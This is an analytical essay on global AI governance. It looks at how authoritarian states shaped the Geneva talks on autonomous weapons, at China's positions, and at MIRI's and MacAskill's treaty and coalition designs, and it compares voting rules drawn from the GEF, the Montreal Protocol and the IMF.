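Russia and Iran had raised sovereignty objections earlier, in UNESCO's talks on AI ethics, but all 193 members still adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. (The United States was not a member at the time.) The recommendation says that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating citizens by their behaviour. China accepted the text, but its police kept using facial recognition. This suggests that repressive governments do not always need to block a rule, because they can sometimes ignore it.

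### A single refusal in Geneva

Talks on a binding weapons agreement have taken place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November a review conference had to decide whether those talks should begin.

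Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Two-thirds of the convention's 128 parties is 86, so if the nearly 100 countries were all parties, they could have opened negotiations under a two-thirds rule.

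Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the need for consensus weakened the proposal. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is the most detailed one. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday, opponents had put alternatives beside every important word, such as "instrument" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol", and during the night the majority retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would have legal force.

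This is the clearest case of an authoritarian government blocking a limit on AI, but Russia had help. Løvold says the United States also weakened the text, and The News International lists it with Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a report in *The Guardian*, says diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was obstructing in bad faith, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

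Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It reports that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany wanted a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO countries in general as open to a protocol, so the British, French and German positions are unclear. In these talks, at least, being a democracy was a poor predictor of wanting binding rules.

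China's and Iran's support may have been easy to give, because a state can safely back a proposal it expects someone else to block. China's own proposals would also ban very little. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it classed weapons as "unacceptable" only if they were lethal, could not be switched off once started, could kill indiscriminately and could evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, while most states wanted to cover all autonomous weapons.

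States have agreed no new weapons law under this convention's consensus rule in 30 years, according to Antena 3. Those that wanted to ban cluster bombs avoided the veto by agreeing a separate treaty in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

Russia's conduct in Geneva may not predict how it would vote on frontier AI. It is fighting a war with drones and wants to develop them without restrictions, so it has strong reasons to oppose limits on such weapons. But it has no developer close to the leading American and Chinese ones, so a cap on the largest training runs would hold back its rivals more than itself. It might support such a cap and still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

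### China

China is the only authoritarian state with developers near the frontier, and its government already regulates them more closely than the American federal government regulates its own. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that their systems' output upholds "core socialist values". Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. These rules combine consumer protection with censorship, and they do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. They are good evidence that the government can make its developers obey, but they give little reason to think it would accept a limit on training.

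China's stated positions on safety are fairly strong. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A government-backed safety framework published in 2024 lists loss of human control among the risks. In November 2026 Xi told Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

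Of the possible safety measures, China seems most likely to oppose a ban on releasing the weights of powerful models. Xi has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Open models give China influence in countries that cannot afford, or do not trust, American ones. Many of those countries would have votes in a universal body and might oppose such a ban for their own reasons.

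China and the United States have begun to discuss AI safety directly. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

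Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one description that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that no "major military operation" would begin without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target mid-battle would break the first version but probably not the second.

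The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. It has no inspectors, definitions or penalties. Mainly one side reported it, and Xi's reported remarks were much more general than Bessent's. Neither VOA nor AsiaOne reports that the September dialogue took place. In Geneva that same week, American delegates cited the Shenzhen conversation on human control but were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Antena 3. The spoken promise could still be useful if the two leaders put it in writing, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

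Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed with the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure would come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. He said the Chinese army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its opponents. That gives China a military reason to keep the promise vague, and the United States has the same reason.

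Such talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

### Would an agreement work without them?

People who want authoritarian powers inside an AI agreement can accept all of this and still argue that an agreement that excluded those powers would not limit the danger. If only the United States and its allies capped the size of training runs, Chinese developers could continue, and the cap would mostly change who reached the most dangerous systems first. Each government would then have a reason to break the cap before the other did. Including China would solve this problem, even if it bargains hard and sometimes blocks a decision.

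In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that starts from this reasoning. MIRI is an American nonprofit whose leaders expect that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if built with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a council that would begin with those two countries.

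The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Since the two founders don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are used for. The draft would also ban some research into better training methods.

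The default in this draft is a ban. If the council could lift the limit only when both founders agreed, a Chinese veto would leave it in place. A veto would be dangerous later, once researchers had found ways to build powerful systems with less computing power, because the limit would then have to be lowered and either founder could block that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

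The draft supports including China much more strongly than it supports giving every country a vote. It would need every country with large numbers of AI chips to accept inspections, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are building large data centres and are autocracies according to V-Dem. A country can accept inspections without having a vote on the rules, although its government may refuse to do so. The argument that the rules need a country's participation to work has little force for the many authoritarian states with no advanced chips. A body led by two governments would also be close to what António Guterres objected to in Shanghai.

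Chinese participation would be just as necessary if China were a democracy with the same companies. American participation is necessary too, and the United States has so far rejected any international control of AI. A treaty that China signed and the United States refused would fail for the same reason as one that China refused.

### Do authoritarian governments keep their commitments?

Including China would achieve little if it signed and then cheated. Research on human rights treaties is discouraging. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years and found that breaches were common, and that countries that had ratified a treaty sometimes behaved worse than otherwise expected. *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland, 2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties practised more torture than other dictatorships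 and were also more likely to join the UN's convention against it. Vreeland argued that rulers who share some power have to make concessions to their opponents, and that signing the convention is an easy concession to make.

But a treaty on AI would resemble arms control more than human rights law. Other governments lose little when a government tortures its own citizens, and few of them retaliate. A government that secretly trains a forbidden system endangers its rivals, so they have a strong reason to look for evidence and respond.

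The record of nuclear inspections partly supports the objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has formally found six countries in breach of their obligations to declare nuclear material and activities: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had authoritarian governments when the breaches took place. (South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments, some after it became a democracy, but the board made no formal finding of a breach.) However, most dictatorships that have promised not to build nuclear weapons have never faced such a finding.

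The kind of dictatorship may matter too. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) found that regimes dominated by a single leader were much more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) found that one-party regimes cooperated more with other countries than personal and military dictatorships did. They linked this to the limits a party places on its leader. These findings are moderately encouraging about China, a one-party state, though less so since Xi removed his own term limit.

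Democracies break commitments in a different way. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* that a new leader with a different base of supporters made a country more likely to violate its alliances, but that this effect was weaker in democracies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), however, argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that changes in government and public opinion make democratic promises harder to keep. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Both departures were public, so other countries could adjust, which they can't do when a breach is secret.

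High compliance rates can also be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states often comply because they agreed only to what they already intended to do. China's promise to keep humans involved in major military operations may be an example, since generals are unlikely to want a war to begin without their involvement.

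Inspection has made a large difference where governments had a reason to cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American inspectors watch, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Inspectors could verify only part of an AI agreement. They can count the chips in a large data centre and check how it uses them, but a small team looking for a cheaper way to train the same system is much easier to hide.

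## Would a coalition of democracies be a better holder of these decisions?

The American delegate Lauren Lovelace opposed the UN's AI panel and proposed that "like-minded nations" cooperate instead. In the 2000s, American officials and scholars designed groups of this kind to act when the UN would not.

### From Warsaw to the AI race

In Warsaw in June 2000, Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, and Bronisław Geremek, Poland's foreign minister, launched the Community of Democracies, which has only ever been a forum. France refused to sign its founding declaration, but 106 governments did, including Egypt and Azerbaijan, neither of which held fair elections.

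Later proposals were more selective and more ambitious. In *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a Concert of Democracies that could authorise the use of force by a supermajority when the Security Council was deadlocked. Countries would select themselves by pledging to hold free elections and protect rights through independent courts. In *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed a similar body of about sixty countries where democracy was firmly rooted. John McCain, who ran for US president in 2008, spoke of a league of more than a hundred. These figures show how much the size of such a body depends on who sets the membership criteria.

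Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy promotion, replied in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008) that democracies disagree too often to act as a bloc. He added that many would suspect the league was a cover for American policy so soon after the invasion of Iraq. The idea lost its best-known political sponsor when McCain lost the election.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the idea of a coalition of democracies for AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He called for an "entente" that would take a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, scaling up fast, and denying rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported the strategy. Its adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually prefer to accept the same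 bargain. Amodei thought the lead might last because AI systems could help build their successors. He said little about how the members would make decisions together.

By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei was more worried about the democracies themselves. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from China and ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among actors that might use AI to seize power, but he ranked democracies with strong AI industries second. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. A month later the US Defense Department pressed his company, Anthropic, to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the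 department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Global cooperation is difficult to combine with the entente, because a coalition trying to stay ahead of China will find it hard to persuade China to slow down.

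### Whose consent makes a body legitimate?

The philosophical case for giving democracies a special role doesn't depend on a race. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when an international institution has the right to make rules. They argue against the traditional answer, which is when states have consented to it, because many governments do not represent their people and so cannot pass on their citizens' authority by consenting. They also think global elections are out of reach because the institutions and shared public life they would need do not exist.

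They propose that an institution is legitimate only if democratic states continue to consent to it, since a democracy that signed a treaty decades ago may have good reason to withdraw its support. The institution must also refrain from serious human rights violations, do better than the feasible alternatives, broadly do what it claims to do, and give outsiders enough information to challenge its rules and goals.

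Buchanan and Keohane add these conditions partly because democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, who cannot vote them out. That worry applies to AI, since a few democracies could make decisions for billions of people who cannot vote in those countries. Their standard therefore gives only limited support to a club of democracies, which could fail it by ignoring everyone else. A universal body with authoritarian members could meet the standard as long as the democracies freely continued to support it.

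The two had been more favorable to coalitions in a 2004 article on preventive war, where they suggested that democracies might act together if the Security Council failed to. But the coalition would have had to answer afterwards to a body that could judge whether the war had been justified. An AI coalition that built a dominant system might leave no one able to hold it to account.

### MacAskill's design

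The most detailed plan for an AI coalition is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. The project would build AGI and, at least for a time, would be the only project allowed to do so. MacAskill's definition of AGI includes working more cheaply than people.

The coalition would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because advanced chips can't be made without their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

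Votes follow equity. The United States has 52 percent and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. Other members can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies may also buy equity, but it carries no votes.

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include which company develops the AI, what limits apply to the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to exclude a country that wants to join. Starting or pausing a particular training run isn't a major decision, so the United States could do either alone, within a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote.

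The table shows which groups could pass a decision if countries held all the equity, all shares were voted, and the eight smaller founders had equal stakes of just under 2 percent. The last column follows the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note, which requires two-thirds of the votes but omits the founders' condition.

| In favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision | Major decision, draft treaty |
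|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No decision can pass without the United States. Together, the nine founders hold only a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds of votes needed for major decisions. If any one of the eight smaller founders dissents, the others need votes from outside the group.

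Most of the restraint on the United States comes from the founders' condition. Under it, any four of the eight smaller founders can block a major decision, even though they hold only about 7.5 percent of the votes. Without it, all eight together could not block one, because the United States could reach the majority it needs with 14.7 percentage points of the vote from other countries. MacAskill says his rules would put meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. The design he describes would do this, but the draft treaty would constrain the United States much less.

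His note also doesn't specify whether unsold and company-held equity counts towards the total. If it doesn't, only 77 points carry votes before any of the 23 percent is sold, and the American 52 make up 67.5 percent of them. Under the draft treaty's wording, the United States could then pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. Requiring two-thirds of all equity, sold or not, would prevent this, as would restoring the founders' condition.

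The design does address the fear that authoritarian governments would obstruct decisions. On V-Dem's figures, they would get about 6 of the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing. If they also bought all 23 points on sale, they would have about 29 percent of the votes, still short of the third needed to block a major decision.

In MacAskill's proposal, how a country is governed matters only for the choice of founders. Any government can join if it buys equity and accepts the rules, and he would encourage China to do so. To stay in good standing, a country must not attack members and must get permission to train models above 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above a threshold a thousand times lower.

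### Would a coalition stay democratic?

MacAskill prefers a coalition to a single country partly because he thinks a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian. He expects each member to fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want that than one leader picked at random.

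A simple calculation shows how strong the second reason could be. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting unchecked power. If the nine have equal votes, the chance that a majority of at least five want it is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 10 if a single country decides alone.

But the nine would not have equal votes. The United States would always be the median voter because it would hold 52 percent of the vote, so the risk on ordinary decisions is again 1 in 10. The protection returns only on major decisions, because an American president would need five other founders to agree.

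The chances are also not independent, because democracies have been weakening in the same years, and a leader who dismantles checks at home gives others a model and an excuse. An ally could also vote for a dictatorship without wanting one. Germany or Japan might support an American demand in return for military protection, much as some members of the UN Human Rights Council vote with China when they depend on its money.

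This matters more because the country with most of the votes is among those whose democracy has weakened. In its 2026 report V-Dem moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years, mainly because Congress and the courts were restraining the president less, though its ratings of American elections held steady. Freedom House gave the country 81 points out of 100 for 2025, down three from a year earlier, and still rates it Free. By both measures Americans can remove their government at an election. But the checks V-Dem found weakening are the ones that would restrain a president who controlled the world's most powerful AI.

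In South Korea, another of the founders, the president declared martial law in December 2024. Parliament voted it down within hours, and he later lost office. Defenders of the coalition can fairly cite this as evidence that established democracies recover. Critics can point out that some of the soldiers in Seoul visibly hesitated, and that an AI system under one leader's command might not.

Older groups of democracies have not been good at holding their members to democratic standards. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece stayed in the alliance under military rule from 1967 to 1974. The European Union can suspend a member's vote, but only if every other government agrees. After the EU opened proceedings against Poland and Hungary, each promised to protect the other. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes rejecting an applicant, but not expelling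 a founder that has stopped being a democracy.

He relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of six. These safeguards would still constrain a president who ignored a lost vote, and they may matter more than the voting rules. They would fail if the United States seized the data centres abroad or secretly copied the weights before they were split.

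MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation that a group led by the United States set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, but permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40 percent. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for a dominant founder giving up its majority. MacAskill's draft treaty is likewise an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

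But the United States needed other countries as customers and partners for its satellites, which gave them leverage when the permanent rules were negotiated. With AGI, the smaller founders may instead lose their leverage over time. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold its chipmaking machines before the project succeeds, but five years afterward the project may no longer need anything from the Netherlands. The smaller founders would therefore be wise to secure the permanent rules at the start.

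MacAskill's best defence is that even weak checks are an improvement if the realistic alternative to this project is the United States building AGI alone. He says a coalition would be more feasible than a UN-led project, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of stalemate in the Security Council. He concedes that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. But a coalition's feasibility is doubtful while the Trump administration rejects outside limits on American AI.

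### Who certifies, and who is left out

A club that admits only democracies has to decide which countries qualify. Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy in December 2021 invited about 110 governments, including Iraq, Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Freedom House rated Not Free at the time. It left out Hungary and Singapore. Pakistan was invited and declined. The choices plainly reflected diplomacy as well as elections. That matters little for a summit, where exclusion brings embarrassment. If membership brought chips and a vote on AGI, every borderline government would have reason to lobby the judges. India would be the hardest case because V-Dem and Freedom House disagree about it.

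One reply is to choose members by an outside democracy index, announced in advance. That would take the decision away from diplomats but give governments a reason to pressure the institute that compiles the index, and V-Dem's margins of error leave the status of 21 countries uncertain. MacAskill avoids the dispute by naming the founders outright, but he then cannot explain on democratic grounds why Germany is a founder and France, Brazil and Botswana are not. Those three are left out because they have neither Five Eyes membership nor an indispensable chip company.

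He admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it only as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. The nine countries have about 760 million people, or 9 percent of humanity. Including all 85 UN members that V-Dem counts as democracies would raise the share to roughly a quarter and come closer to the broad democratic consent that Buchanan and Keohane have in mind.

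The reserved equity changes little. India, for example, would get about 1 percent of the votes, around half the average smaller founder's share, although it has nearly twice as many people as all nine founders combined. Countries in good standing would also receive cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Most of these are benefits, not decision rights. The sovereignty promise is the most valuable and the hardest to enforce, because the countries relying on it would by then be far weaker than the project.

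Countries that are not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, which would put heavy pressure on governments deciding whether to cooperate. Forethought itself says that countries outside an American project would risk "total disempowerment". Democracies that joined under that threat would have consented, but hardly as freely as Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires.

Defenders of a coalition can answer that every arrangement leaves someone out, and that a universal body would give citizens of authoritarian states no vote either. This is a good reply to the objection that a coalition excludes exiles and dissidents, but it doesn't justify excluding the people of the 76 democracies outside the founding group, whose governments do represent them.

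### What excluded governments can build instead

A government that is shut out can also join or start a rival organisation. The Soviet Union stayed out of the satellite organisation Intelsat and in 1971 founded Intersputnik with eight allies, giving each member one vote.

China has done something similar for AI, although nobody had shut it out of the UN bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil, ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By November there were 38 founding members, and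 China's foreign ministry was inviting others to join, according to the business outlet Yicai. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it less than two weeks later, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

The first 29 signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, include Senegal and South Africa, which V-Dem classifies as democracies, as it does Brazil. But roughly three-quarters of the signatories named so far are autocracies by V-Dem's classification, compared with 45 percent of the UN's members. A government that wants less authoritarian influence over AI rules would therefore do better in a universal body than in this one.

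It is still unclear what the organisation can do. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. The ministry's summary mentions no membership conditions or voting rule. Zakon.kz, a Kazakh legal news site, adds that members are to develop common approaches to governance, standards and safety, for civilian purposes only. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

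*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the best account of where the organisation fits. They wrote it before the signing, based on the organisation's proposed design. They coded fifteen AI governance arrangements by how each admits members, how developed its institutions are, and what it emphasises. Four screen members by shared values: the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's code of conduct for developers, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and a network of AI safety institutes. Four are open to every state: the two Chinese initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation, and the UN's panel and Dialogue, which the study counts as one. The rest are regional groups, narrower clubs, or the OECD's principles, where entry depends on a country's capabilities.

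The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 on its emphasis on each of five principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. The Chinese organisation scored +2, the UN bodies 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. They found no organisation already operating that had open membership, no political test and a focus on development.

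Part of this result comes from the scoring method. Subtracting safety from sovereignty treats them as opposites, yet the Chinese action plan that accompanied the proposal lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The coders also scored the organisation on a founding statement but several of its rivals on negotiated legal texts, and nobody has yet checked whether a second team would assign the same scores. The membership findings are more reliable because they rest on facts about who may join. Guey and colleagues gave the organisation 1 out of 5 for machinery because it had no published budget, secretariat or decision rules.

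They made three predictions, and the signatures now allow a first test of them. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, which has happened, since no G7 or EU country is among those named so far. They expected no political condition for entry, which is consistent with signatories ranging from Cuba to Brazil. And they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to shared democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. This overlap is small but important, because these countries have declined to choose between the two camps, and a coalition that demanded exclusive loyalty might lose them.

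Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It is easy to see why that would appeal to Kenya, a signatory that would be outside MacAskill's founding group. If the nine founders voted against releasing the weights of a powerful model, the decision would bind their own project, but a Chinese developer of open models could still offer a Kenyan hospital a system. The hospital could download it, run it on its own computers and keep using it even if a foreign government ordered it withdrawn. The system would probably cost less, and it might also have had less safety testing.

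## Can voting rules limit the harm?

Authoritarian governments would hold nearly half the seats in a universal AI body, but the states that write its charter can decide how much power each seat carries. They can restrict the subjects members vote on, count votes in different ways, or take the vote away from a member that breaks the rules.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't help much by itself. If all 193 UN members vote yes or no, the votes needed to pass a proposal and the votes needed to block it always add up to 194, so each vote added to the requirement makes it harder for authoritarian governments to pass a bad rule, such as one ordering developers to hand over users' conversations, but easier for them to block a good one. To reduce both harms at once, a charter has to treat some questions or some voters differently from others.

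### Limits on what members may vote on

The rules could let members vote on dangers that cross borders, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, but not on how another member uses AI at home or what a model may say about politics. A majority then couldn't order a Californian company to enforce another country's law against insulting its president.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects mostly in developing countries, has a limit of this kind. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) lists five areas in which its council can spend money: biodiversity, climate change, international waters, land degradation, and chemicals and waste. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten limits on gases the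 treaty already lists, and the decision binds even those who voted no. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI treaty could cover only a few listed subjects, such as incident reporting and limits on training, and require an amendment to add others. That would protect people from any repression that depends on the obedience of foreign companies. It would not limit domestic surveillance, and a repressive government could tell its critics that its police cameras were outside the treaty body's authority. Governments would also argue over what belongs on the list. In the cybercrime talks, several presented speech offences as a national security issue. Changing the list therefore has to be harder than making decisions on the subjects already listed.

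Limiting the subjects that can be put to a vote does less to prevent obstruction. But it may make governments more willing to accept majority votes, since they would know in advance what they could lose.

### Counting the votes twice

Under a double majority, a proposal must win a vote that is counted in two ways. Members of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) first look for consensus. If they fail, any council member can demand a formal vote. The proposal then passes only if its supporters make up 60 percent of the participating countries and have given 60 percent of the money. This was a compromise between rich donors, who wanted votes to follow contributions, and developing countries, which wanted one vote each. GEF counts all the money a country has given over the years, so a newly rich government can't buy much influence with one large payment.

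The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* had two voting rules that counted both countries and their share of consumption. Under the first, the main gases would be cut by half unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Because the cut was the default, countries that used a little over a third of the gases could keep it in force against everyone else. Changing the limits later required two-thirds of the parties with at least half of total consumption, which let the biggest users, most of them rich, block a change.

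In 1990 the parties replaced that test of consumption. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) requires separate majorities of the developing countries covered by special terms and of all the other parties. To be in the developing group, a country must use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main gases per person each year. Countries are much easier to sort this way than into democracies and autocracies.

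The parties have repeatedly tightened or adjusted the limits. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from 1990 onward, and one set took effect as recently as June 2019, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. Every UN member belongs to the treaty, including every autocracy, and the world has stopped making nearly all the ozone-damaging gases it set out to eliminate. The treaty is the best evidence that a universal body with binding votes can restrain a technology.

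The comparison makes AI look easier to govern than it is, though. Companies had substitutes for the gases, a fund paid poor countries' costs, and the parties banned imports of the gases from countries outside the treaty. Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

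A double majority mainly protects against bad proposals, because their supporters have to win both majorities. It also gives opponents of a safety measure two ways to block it.

### Weighted votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives the richer of its 191 members more votes. Decisions in its Board of Governors usually need half of the votes, but some important ones need 85 percent, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). The United States, with about 16.5 percent, is the only country that can block the 85 percent decisions alone. These include changes to members' shares of the votes, so China can't get a larger share without American agreement and still has about 6 percent, although it produces about a sixth of the world's output.

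The same study shows why negotiators should consider the threshold for passing a decision as well as each member's share of the votes. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes. If a decision needs 51 votes, any two members can pass it together, so the smallest has as much power as either of the others. If it needs 85, both large members have to agree, and the smallest member's vote makes no difference.

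Weighting votes by money or computing power would take away most authoritarian governments' ability to obstruct, but it would give that ability to one or two large states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers who should be able to block changes when AI chips themselves enforce agreed rules, so that a vote could take effect without any government's help. If a large state lacked the votes to block a change, others could combine against it, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip or model that mainly it uses, for instance to make it share its technology. Large states would therefore probably insist on a veto, according to the paper, although some people may want a majority to be able to overrule a state that has become too powerful.

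In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a commercial version called open global investment. One or more companies, American in his main example, would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide. Even rival governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. In his illustration, an ordinary share has one vote, a second class has ten and a third has a thousand. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but the company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

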